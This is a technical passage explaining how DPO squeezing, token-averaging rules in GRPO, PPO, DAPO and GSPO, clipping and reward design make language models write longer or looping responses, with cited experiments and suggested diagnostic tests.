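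Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows that in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, the token that training pushes down always loses probability and the most probable of the other tokens always gains. This squeezing effect tends to be stronger when the model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few tokens, as they usually are after pretraining, and when the token being pushed down is less likely.

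DPO often meets both conditions, because many preference datasets contain rejected answers that came from other models and that the model being trained would hardly ever write. DPO also keeps pushing on a token's raw score at nearly full strength until the pair's margin has grown enough to reduce the pair's weight, whereas the unlikelihood penalty described earlier fades as the token's probability approaches zero.

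Once one token has nearly all the probability at each step, sampling behaves much like greedy decoding. If that token begins a copy of earlier text, the model is likely to loop, and a stop token ranked second is unlikely to be sampled and end the output.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response while training small Pythia and Qwen models on preference pairs. Under prolonged DPO, even the chosen answers became less likely, as did rephrased and unrelated answers, while the text that greedy decoding would produce became more likely. This is good evidence for the shift in probability, but the evidence that the shift leads to loops is weaker. Ren gives the example of a model writing "The capital of China is the capital of China is the capital", and associates such output with overly aggressive preference training or data with too little variety. However, one example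 doesn't show how often loops occur, and the link between the probability shift and loops is still inferred from how greedy decoding behaves.

Later studies also attribute the squeezing to the push on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found it in models that also read images, when the rejected answer was easy to tell apart from the chosen one. It attributes the effect to the unregulated push rather than to preference optimisation itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to updates in directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with a training method that takes this curvature into account. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reduces it by weakening the push on the rejected answer. *Investigating on RLHF methodology*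 (2024) found that DPO can even reduce loops when the rejected answers are themselves loops.

### Separating the causes in a verbose or looping model

To find out whether the pairs or the loss made a model verbose, a developer has to change one while holding the other fixed. The pairs should still differ in length, but for every size of gap the longer response should be preferred as often as the shorter one, as in Singhal and colleagues' experiment. Using only pairs of equal length would not work, because the loss would then add up the same number of tokens on both sides, and the problem would be expected to disappear under either explanation. The balanced set will be smaller, so the developer has to remove random pairs from the original set until the two are the same size.

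The developer then trains three models from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and compares their answer lengths with that checkpoint's:

| Original pairs, DPO | Balanced pairs, DPO | Balanced pairs, equal token counts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Length bias in the pairs |
| Longer | Longer | Unchanged | The sum over tokens in the loss |
| Longer | Longer | Longer | A preference for detail or formatting, or bias that appears only in the model's own answers |

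A fourth run, with the original pairs and equal token counts, shows how much the loss amplifies the bias in the pairs. Real results will usually fall between these rows, so interpreting them depends on how large each change is relative to the spread between random seeds. In Lu and colleagues' repeats with three seeds, average length varied from 372 to 378 tokens, so a difference of 30 tokens would be meaningful in a set-up like theirs.

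The runs should share the same β, because β also affects length. Park and colleagues got longer answers with a smaller β, while Lu and colleagues, using SamPO on Llama 3, got shorter ones, averaging 317 tokens at β = 0.01 and 424 at β = 0.5. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, which probably strengthens whatever tendency the training has towards longer or shorter answers. Using equal token counts also shrinks the total update, so a shorter answer may only mean that the model has learned less. Comparing the models' length-controlled win rates and their drift from the reference helps rule this out.

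If a model loops, the developer should measure the loop rate, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and the average probability of the top token at several checkpoints during DPO. If both answers become less likely while the top token's probability and the loop rate rise, squeezing is a likely cause. To test this, the developer can replace the rejected answers with poor answers sampled from the model itself, which start out more likely, and train again from the same starting checkpoint. If the model still loops, the developer should recheck the fine-tuning data.

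## Checking how the reinforcement learning loss averages over tokens

Some models write reasonably short traces after fine-tuning and preference training, then much longer ones after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The cause may be the loss rather than the reward, because a plain correctness check ignores length. The loss turns one reward per rollout into an update for every token, and a single line of code determines whether each rollout or each token counts equally. According to *What Broke & Why*, two runs that differ only in this line can produce one model that writes concisely and another that rambles. Researchers disagree about which version makes a model write more.

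### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G rollouts. If rollout i earns reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Training then raises this objective:

J = (1/G) × Σ over rollouts i of [ (1/T_i) × Σ over tokens of min(r × A_i, clip(r) × A_i) ]

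T_i is the number of tokens in the rollout. For each token, r is its probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With a typical ε of 0.2, a token's probability can rise or fall by about 20% before the batch stops pushing it further. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

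At the start of an update r is 1, so the gradient with respect to each token's log-probability is proportional to A_i / T_i. Dividing by T_i is *per-response averaging*, which some papers call a sample-level or sequence-level loss. Rollouts with the same advantage get the same total weight, so each token in a longer rollout gets less.

### How the division can lengthen wrong answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and the model's responses grew longer as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that dividing each response's loss by its length may explain part of the growth. The table illustrates this argument with groups of four rollouts, where a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

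| Rewards | Answer | Advantage | Per token, 200 tokens | Per token, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Right | 1.732 | 0.0087 | 0.00087 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Wrong | −0.577 | −0.0029 | −0.00029 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | Right | 0.577 | 0.0029 | 0.00029 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | −1.732 | −0.0087 | −0.00087 |

Dividing by length gives a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Right answers of the same lengths get the opposite effect, with ten times the encouragement per token for the short one. Three of the four rollouts in the first group are wrong, so most of them push the model towards longer answers, while most in the second group are right and push it towards shorter ones.

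Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that this accounts only for the denominator. A longer response also has more terms in the sum, so the total penalty is −0.577 at either length. That is correct, but a few early tokens may determine whether a response is short or long, and the penalty on each of those tokens is a tenth as large in the long response. The paper's own proof that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two correct answers more strongly relies on the same division by length.

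They also identify a cause of longer outputs that doesn't depend on how the loss averages over tokens. The stop token of a wrong answer gets a negative advantage like all its other tokens, so the update makes the model less likely to stop there. The update for a right answer makes stopping more likely.

### Dr. GRPO and the same division in PPO code

Liu, Chen and colleagues' corrected loss, *Dr. GRPO*, replaces T_i with a constant, such as the maximum response length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. In the first group above, each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.25, and every token gets the same share of it, however long the answer is.

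Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was trained on competition mathematics problems with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both losses while the reward was rising. After the reward began rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was about the same. The responses of a Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining also grew longer under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO again reduced the growth.

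Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length, so these runs can't show how much of the effect came from the change to length. With 16 rollouts, a question that the model gets right once has about 48% of the total weight of a question that it gets right eight times. Without the division by the standard deviation, this falls to 23%. Dr. GRPO therefore gives relatively less weight to the hardest questions, where most rollouts are wrong and probably long, and this alone might shorten wrong answers.

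Code for other methods can also divide by response length. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is the older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO descends, and its published objective sums over the tokens without this division. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of one fixed length, so dividing by that length only changes the scale of the loss. Developers therefore can't tell from a method's name how its loss averages over tokens and have to read the code.

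### The conflict over token-level losses

ByteDance and its academic partners also dropped per-response averaging in *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models. DAPO adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides once, by the total number of tokens:

J = (1 / Σ T_i) × Σ over rollouts Σ over tokens of min(r × A_i, clip(r) × A_i)

This *token-level loss* gives every token in the group the same weight. The developers noticed that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. They thought per-response averaging penalised these patterns too weakly and so let responses grow unhealthily long. They reported that the token-level loss made the growth healthier and training more stable.

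Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, reached the opposite conclusion while training a model with a trillion weights. They began with a token-level loss because the base model wrote short responses and they wanted longer reasoning. Accuracy rose, but the traces filled up with redundant steps and circular logic. They then had the trained model pick its shortest correct traces and cut the redundant parts, and they fine-tuned the base model on the result. For the next round of reinforcement learning, they switched to per-response averaging because they expected a token-level loss to make the traces grow without limit again.

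Ring-Zero's first loss sums over tokens without dividing by response length. This is the same rule as Dr. GRPO's, apart from the standard deviation and some differences in clipping. Tang and colleagues therefore blame growing responses on much the same rule that Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend as a fix.

#### Ring-Zero's evidence

Tang and colleagues ran their comparisons on a smaller model with 104 billion weights, because running them on the full-size model would have cost too much. In one comparison, they changed only how they averaged the loss. Responses grew substantially longer under the token-level loss and stayed about the same length under per-response averaging.

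They also tracked simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Its traces on these kept getting longer as training continued, a pattern they call *length inertia*. The model could hardly have needed the extra text, since it had solved these questions with less. In GRPO, a question produces no update when all its rollouts earn the same reward, so at least some of this growth probably carried over from harder questions.

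In another comparison, Tang and colleagues limited responses to either 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, responses were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only marginally higher. They conclude that the model uses whatever length it is allowed. However, the limit could also produce this result by itself, regardless of how the loss is averaged. A response that reaches the limit before it finishes gets no reward, so a 16,000-token limit both cuts off long responses and trains the model to avoid them.

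Tang and colleagues argue that a token-level loss gives longer responses more credit. But it also penalizes long wrong answers more, so this explanation is incomplete unless long responses are also more often right or something else weakens the penalty. They also found that a loosely specified format reward could lengthen outputs, so the loss isn't the only possible cause, even in their system.

### Whether the share of right answers resolves the conflict

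Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, suggest that whether per-response averaging shortens or lengthens responses depends on the model's accuracy. Responses shrink when most rollouts are right, because the preference for short right answers dominates, and grow when most are wrong, because the tolerance for long wrong answers dominates. Per-response averaging could therefore have lengthened responses early in DAPO's training and held them steady later in Ring-Zero's, when the model was already accurate.

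GRPO's advantages weaken this argument because they give the rarer outcome more weight. When one rollout in four is right, its advantage is three times as large as each wrong one's, so right and wrong rollouts balance. Suppose the first token decides whether a response will have 200 tokens or 2,000, and responses of either length are right a quarter of the time. For short responses, the push on that token is +0.0087 in one case out of four and −0.0029 in the other three, which averages to zero, as it does for long responses. This holds at any accuracy, as long as length and correctness are unrelated. Liu, Yin and colleagues themselves note that the two sides are generally balanced in GRPO and that the bias there isn't very significant.

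The bias can return if the model can predict partway through a trace whether it is likely to succeed. In a passage where almost every continuation fails, there are few positive updates to cancel the negative ones, so the weaker penalty on long continuations makes them relatively more likely. Short continuations become relatively more likely in a passage where almost every continuation succeeds. Accuracy would then affect the bias, because it determines how much of the text comes from each kind of passage.

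The experiments fit the accuracy rule only partly. Ring-Zero's switch to per-response averaging fits, because the trillion-weight model was already scoring 88% on the 2026 AIME by then. The comparison on the 104-billion-weight model fits less well. That model started from a base model without reasoning training, which presumably got many problems wrong, yet per-response averaging kept its response length flat instead of increasing it.

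A result from Fatemi and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the accuracy rule. They trained a small reasoning model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. In every set, under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. Under the rule, training on the 16% set should have made responses longer, at least at first.

#### Whether the long rollouts are right

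A better candidate is whether long rollouts are right more or less often than short ones. For the earlier group with one right answer and three wrong ones, the table shows how each of the two rules splits the group's total weight between the right answer and the wrong ones.

| Lengths in the group | Per-response, right | Per-response, wrong | Token-level, right | Token-level, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
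| Right 500 tokens, wrong 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Right 2,000 tokens, wrong 500 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

A token-level loss gives more weight to longer rollouts, whether they succeed or fail. If the long rollouts are mostly failures, the loss penalises them more heavily and should slow the growth in length. If the policy needs long rollouts to get problems right, the loss reinforces them more heavily and should speed up that growth. This would explain both complaints, since the DAPO developers were looking at long samples full of gibberish, while Tang and colleagues started from a base model whose short responses left little room for reasoning.

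It would also explain Fatemi and colleagues' result, because their model's right answers averaged 3,518 tokens on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, while its wrong answers averaged 11,519. Both averaging rules would teach such a model to write less. But neither *DAPO* nor *Ring-Zero* compares the lengths of right and wrong rollouts during training, so this remains a hypothesis.

Other researchers have defended each rule by pointing to different parts of this table. *EviRover* (2026) opposes token-level losses for training agents because they upset the balance between right and wrong rollouts and let a few very long ones dominate an update. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between a brief and a long mode of reasoning. It prefers a token-level loss because per-response averaging would weaken learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.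 *λ-GRPO* (2025) learns the length preference during training, through a parameter λ. The loss favours longer responses when λ is positive, shorter ones when it is negative, and neither when it is zero.

### Why responses shrink under GSPO

*Group sequence policy optimisation*, or GSPO, shows that the averaging rule can have different effects depending on how the loss clips its updates. Its developers wanted to make training more stable, especially for models that route each token through only some of their weights. Where GRPO calculates r separately for each token, GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole response:

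s = (new probability of the response / old probability of the response)^(1/T)

The objective then averages min(s × A, clip(s) × A) over the rollouts. The exponent 1/T has the same effect on the update as GRPO's division, so each token in a long response still contributes less.

When a response's ratio s passes the clipping limit, GSPO drops the whole response from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only some of its tokens. Developers also commonly set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one. Liu, Yin and colleagues used limits of 0.998 and 1.0025, so a right answer whose ratio has risen to 1.0022 still counts, but a wrong answer whose ratio has fallen by the same amount, to 0.9978, is dropped. Clipping therefore removes more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining right answers outweigh the remaining wrong ones, and dividing by length favours the shorter right answers, so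 responses shrink.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, with each loss and otherwise identical settings. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. Both losses divide by length, so the division alone can't explain the difference. Clipping is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it by making the clipping limits symmetrical.

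The paper's own method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by the response's length, which cancels the division by length. The table compares models trained with GSPO and LUSPO. Length is the average number of tokens per response on validation problems, and accuracy is measured on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
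| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Cancelling the division made responses 51% and 63% longer, whereas dropping it had limited response length in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiments. The extra length wasn't clearly wasted, because accuracy also improved.

The training problems also affected whether responses grew or shrank. Under GSPO, the image model's responses collapsed in length when it trained on one set of mostly scientific questions with pictures. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems, its responses grew under the same loss. This fits the accuracy rule, since harder problems lead to more wrong answers, but harder problems may also need longer solutions.

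### PPO's advantage estimates

Fatemi and colleagues make a separate argument about PPO, which estimates advantages differently. PPO trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict at each token what reward the response will eventually earn. A token's advantage then combines the later changes in this prediction:

A_t = δ_t + λ × δ_(t+1) + λ² × δ_(t+2) + …

Each δ is the change at one step, including the actual reward at the end, and λ, commonly 0.95, reduces the influence of later steps. (It has nothing to do with the λ in λ-GRPO.) If the prediction barely changes until the reward arrives and differs from it by R, the last token gets an advantage of R and a token k steps earlier gets λ^k × R. These add up to about R / (1 − λ), or 20R, for any response longer than about 100 tokens. Averaged over T tokens, the loss is therefore

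loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.05 at 200 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000. For a right answer the loss is negative, and it is lowest when the answer is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO is biased towards long wrong answers and short right ones whenever λ is below 1. At λ = 1 this bias disappears from the main term, but errors in the value model's predictions add up over the response, and training can become slow or unstable.

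A lower loss on long wrong answers doesn't by itself show that training produces them, because each update only changes the probabilities of tokens in responses that the policy has already written. The advantages suggest a more direct cause. In a wrong answer, the stop token gets the full penalty, while a token 100 steps earlier gets 0.6% of it. The model therefore mainly learns to avoid the last few dozen tokens of such an answer, including the decision to stop.

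To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and every response earned a reward of −0.5. As training went on, responses became longer and the loss fell. With a constant negative reward, their formula makes the loss fall whenever responses lengthen, whatever the reason, so this correlation isn't the direct evidence they present it as that reducing the loss drives the growth. The growth itself is better evidence, because long and short responses earned the same reward and training therefore can't have reinforced length for leading to right answers.

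GRPO behaved very differently on four unsolvable problems, where the model's outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and only the drift penalty remains. If a model trained with GRPO rambles, it therefore probably didn't learn to do so directly from problems it never solves, unless another reward, such as one for format, gave its rollouts different scores.

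Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to shorten traces, by training on problems that the model could solve at least occasionally. Training on only eight such problems cut R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses on MATH-500 from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens and its accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. On the 2024 AIME, length fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens and accuracy from 32.5% to 30.0%. They chose checkpoints partly for their short responses, so the small losses in accuracy reflect that choice. Much of the original length evidently contributed little, and the same kind of reinforcement learning removed it once the model could sometimes solve the training problems.

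### How much of the growth the averaging explains

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed only the averaging. The table shows the results of replacing per-response averaging with equal weight for every token.

| Model | Rest of the method | Response length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | Healthier growth | 41% to 42% |
| Ling-2.5-flash (104B) | Ring-Zero, first stage | From flat to growing | Not stated |
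| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 51% longer | 11.8% to 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 63% longer | 76.7% to 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Not reported | 35.8% to 36.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | Not reported | 49.5% to 48.8% |

The first four rows come from the studies already described. The last two come from *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and give each model's best average accuracy across six tests during training.

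Averaging can clearly change response length greatly. In three of the four comparisons that describe length, equal token weights lengthened responses, while DAPO's developers found the reverse. Liu, Chen and colleagues' claim that per-response averaging inflates length therefore doesn't hold in general. Their own runs suggest that even where it does hold, it doesn't explain all the growth, since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was improving. Some of that early growth may have been useful reasoning.

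Huang and colleagues come closest to explaining the disagreement. They measured the gap in length between right and wrong responses, and how much length varied overall. Wrong responses were systematically longer, so the token-level loss gave them disproportionate weight. This gap was larger for Qwen3-1.7B, which generally ended up more accurate with per-response averaging. Response lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had slightly higher peak accuracy with the token-level loss. The accuracy differences are only about one point between single runs, and the study doesn't report whether either rule made responses longer.

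Their alternative averages the loss over tokens separately for the right and wrong rollouts, then weights each average by the number of rollouts in that set. This restores the 50–50 balance in the earlier table but doesn't reduce the weight of long responses within each set. The alternative gave the best or nearly the best accuracy in most of their comparisons, and kept its gains better late in training than the token-level loss did.

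Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested the role of wrong answers in another way. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, the model's wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The same happened under a simpler method that made right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. When they trained only on right answers, the growth disappeared.

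This result supports the idea that updates from wrong answers drive the growth, but it doesn't show that the division by length is responsible, because training only on right answers also removes every update that discourages stopping. Accuracy was also lower, at 54% compared with 71% under GRPO. Part of the growth may not reflect a change in the model's behavior, because as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which tend to produce longer attempts.

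### Testing the averaging rule on a long-winded model

The developer can first check the line of code that reduces the token losses to one number. If it averages within each response before averaging across responses, it uses per-response averaging. If it adds up every token's loss and divides once, it uses a token-level loss. The developer can also check the clipping limits and the division by the standard deviation, because both affect which rollouts have the most influence.

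The developer can then use saved training rollouts to check whether the loss is likely to make responses longer or shorter. For each prompt with both right and wrong rollouts, the developer compares their lengths, again counting those that hit the token limit separately. If the remaining wrong rollouts are much longer than the right ones, neither averaging rule gives the model an obvious reason to write more overall, and the developer should look at what happens within wrong answers. If the right ones are longer, a token-level loss is a more likely cause of the extra length. It also helps to count how many right and wrong rollouts clipping removes, since a large imbalance could shorten responses, as it apparently did under GSPO.

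The decisive test is to train again from the checkpoint that preceded reinforcement learning, once with each averaging rule, keeping the prompts, rewards, clipping and token limit the same. Changing the rule can also change the overall size of the updates, so one run may learn faster. Comparing the runs at the same accuracy rather than the same number of steps largely avoids this problem. Each run needs a repeat with another random seed.

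The developer should also test the models from both runs on a fixed set of questions that the starting checkpoint already solved every time. Longer traces on these questions are probably waste, while longer traces on newly solved problems may be why the model solved them. If traces on the easy questions grow under one averaging rule but not the other, the averaging is a cause. If they grow about equally under both, the developer should next examine the reward, including how it treats responses that reach the length limit.

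## Checking what the reward pays for in reasoning training

A reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on length, so it doesn't discourage extra text. Developers often add rewards for format, good reasoning steps or meeting a judge's criteria, and some of these directly reward extra text.

### When tokens cost nothing

Suppose a policy reaches an answer after 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. It can then check its work, which takes another 500 tokens and corrects a fifth of the errors.

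| Checks | Tokens | Accuracy | Gain from the last check, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 90.0% | – |
| 1 | 1,500 | 92.0% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 95.9% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 98.9% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 11,000 | 99.9% | 0.03 |

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the best policy keeps checking until it reaches its length limit. Even the twentieth check raises the expected reward, although it uses 500 tokens and fixes only about one answer in 3,500. If the reward subtracted 0.01 for every 500 tokens, the best policy would stop after the fourth check.

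In real training, chance differences between rollouts hide gains as small as the last one. An answer-only reward therefore strongly encourages the first few checks and barely encourages the later ones. It doesn't discourage the later ones either, so if something else lengthens responses, such as the way the loss averages over tokens, the reward won't counteract it.

Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, give a more formal version of the argument, based on entropy. On average, seeing one more token of a response can't increase the uncertainty about its final answer:

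H(answer | prompt, first t + 1 tokens) ≤ H(answer | prompt, first t tokens)

They conclude that a policy can make its answer more certain just by writing more, even if the added text contains little information. This doesn't follow, because a token that carries no information about the answer leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The formula also measures how predictable the answer is, not whether it is right, and a model can come to assign a very high probability to a wrong answer. The simpler point, that nothing in the reward penalises extra tokens, doesn't depend on the formula.

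### How dropping easy problems makes it worse

Developers often remove easy problems before reinforcement learning, because a group of rollouts that are all correct uses computing time without producing a GRPO update. The problems that remain tend to need long solutions, and Bounhar and colleagues argue that the policy comes to associate reward with length.

To see why, suppose each check also turns 1% of right answers into wrong ones. On an easy problem that the policy solves 98% of the time, a check gains 0.4 percentage points and loses about 1, so it slightly lowers accuracy. On a hard problem with 40% accuracy, it gains 12 points and loses 0.4. A policy trained on equal numbers of both gains 5.5 points on average from checking. If it trains only on the hard ones, it gains 11.6, and its training includes no problems where checking lowers accuracy.

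Problems that the policy always solves can't provide this correction. If the policy samples 16 rollouts per problem, all 16 are correct 72% of the time on a problem it solves with 98% accuracy, but only 3% of the time on one it solves with 80% accuracy. The useful problems to keep are therefore the moderately easy ones.

Bounhar and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model. They sampled 16 responses to each problem, removed the problems that the model solved every time, and gave extra weight to the moderately easy ones. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and limiting responses to 16,000 tokens. At the start, more than 15% of responses hit the limit. Over 1,050 steps, responses became much shorter, fewer hit the limit, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from about 33% to 70% under the same limit. Responses stayed short during a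 second stage of training on harder problems. The final model matched the original model's accuracy with responses nearly half as long.

The token limit probably contributed to the shorter responses, since it penalises long responses on hard problems too, and Bounhar and colleagues describe it as part of the pressure towards brevity. Much of the rise from 33% probably came from more responses finishing within the limit.

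Tang and colleagues draw the opposite lesson about training data from Ring-Zero. They found that 67.6% of their math problems could be solved within 4,000 tokens, and argue that training on too many simple problems wastes computing time and stalls learning. They may be right if the goal is to raise accuracy on the hardest problems. But their model's traces also kept growing on questions it had already solved, which easier problems are supposed to prevent.

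### The case for long reasoning

Longer traces can also be useful computation. A network does a fixed amount of work per token, so a problem that needs many dependent steps needs many tokens. A longer trace also lets the model backtrack when an approach fails. On this view, reinforcement learning lengthens responses because longer responses solve more problems, and a penalty on length would remove the ability the training was meant to produce.

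Ring-Zero provides some of the best evidence for this. In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues trained one model to work in three modes, each with a different token limit. The system prompt sets the mode. The table gives each mode's accuracy on two contests and on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems.

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
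| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

Going from about 2,400 to 8,100 tokens raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points. The next 12,700 tokens added 0.6 points on the AIME and 4.3 on HMMT, so whether they were worthwhile depends on the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the low mode, which trained on easier questions.

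Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, go further and argue that hard problems make slow reasoning inevitable. They studied *looped models*, which write no reasoning trace. Such a model applies the same layers to its internal state repeatedly until the state settles, then produces an answer from it. They gave several of these models Sudoku, mazes, and arithmetic and visual puzzles, started each model from many slightly different states, and counted the loops it took to settle.

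On hard problems, a tiny change in the starting state could make a run take many times longer. The slow runs spent a long time near *saddle points*, states that attract the process from some directions and let it escape in others. When the researchers decoded these states, they found almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path into a dead end.

Lai and colleagues trained a small looped model to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. Early in training, it settled quickly, usually on a wrong answer. After about 150,000 steps, those wrong answers became saddle points, so the model no longer stayed at them permanently. It began to solve the problems at the same time as it began to slow down by taking long detours. The instability appeared only in the unknowns that needed several steps of elimination, not in those the model could find by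 direct substitution.

This is good evidence that detours can be part of solving a hard problem. It is much weaker evidence about overlong reasoning in language models, because a language model has to learn when to end its trace, while a looped model stops when its state settles. Problem difficulty also can't explain why a model's traces on the same easy question get longer during training, as they did in Ring-Zero.

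### Longer traces and scattered answers

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) measured how much of the added length helps in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning, using several methods that discourage length to different degrees, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. This produced policies with a range of average lengths.

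In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best policy averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right, while the policy trained without a restraint on length averaged over 12,000 and got 19.5%. The pattern also appeared on programming tasks. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unrestrained policy did as well as the best restrained one or slightly better. So the best length depends on the model, and training without a length restraint doesn't always produce responses longer than that.

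The study also found that the longest traces weren't simply worse. For each problem, Nohara and colleagues took many samples and found the *mode*, the answer that came up most often. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems on which the mode is right. *Mode leakage* measures how widely the samples scatter:

mode leakage = average over problems of (1 − share of samples that give the mode)

Suppose a policy answers one problem ten times, giving the right answer four times and six different wrong answers. The most common answer, or mode, is right, although only 40% of the samples are, and the leakage is 60%. As average length increased, mode accuracy (the share of problems where the mode is right) kept rising, even where ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning also led more of the individual samples to give an answer other than the mode.

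Someone who samples many answers and takes a majority vote may therefore prefer the policy that writes longer answers, even though it uses considerably more tokens. That policy is less accurate when only one answer is sampled.

#### A test for wasted tokens

The study suggests two additions to the earlier test of running the same model with less reasoning. The developer can draw at least 16 samples per problem at each reasoning length and record mode accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. The developer should also split the problems by how often the starting checkpoint solved them, because a single average can show a gain from hard problems even when the extra reasoning is wasted on easy ones.

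The extra tokens are useful if both kinds of accuracy rise with length, and wasted if neither does. If only mode accuracy rises, the reasoning still leads to right answers, but the policy is becoming less reliable, and the developer has to decide whether a majority vote is practical.

The first step is to count the responses that hit the token limit. They usually have no final answer, so they lower ordinary accuracy but barely change the most common answer. Scattered reasoning has the same effect, and raising the limit will distinguish the two causes.

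### Verifiers against reward models

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward and the training prompts separately for Qwen3-4B-Base. Each run used the same reinforcement learning method and 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a *verifier*, which checks the final answer, or a reward model.

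The table gives median tokens per answer on two tests of open-ended prompts (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard) and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The two verifier runs had medians between 434 and 440 tokens on AlpacaEval.

| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval tokens | Arena-Hard tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 668 | 613 | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 434–440 | 734 | 29.9% |
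| Many subjects | Verifier | 434–440 | 740 | 35.1% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 400 | 698 | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 528 | Not stated | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 892 | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 729 | 970 | 61.2% |

The policy trained with a reward model wrote longer answers than the one trained with a verifier only when the prompts allowed longer answers. On the mathematics prompts, it wrote slightly less. On questions from many subjects it wrote about a fifth more, and with chat prompts the difference was larger still. A developer who finds that answers grew longer after training with a reward model should therefore check the prompts as well as the reward model's length bias.

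The longer answers were also better by most measures. The win rate corrects for length. On Arena-Hard, with scores corrected for length and formatting, the chat-trained policy scored 77.0% and the mathematics policy trained with a verifier scored 62.8%. These corrections are imperfect, but they make it unlikely that the whole gain came from length.

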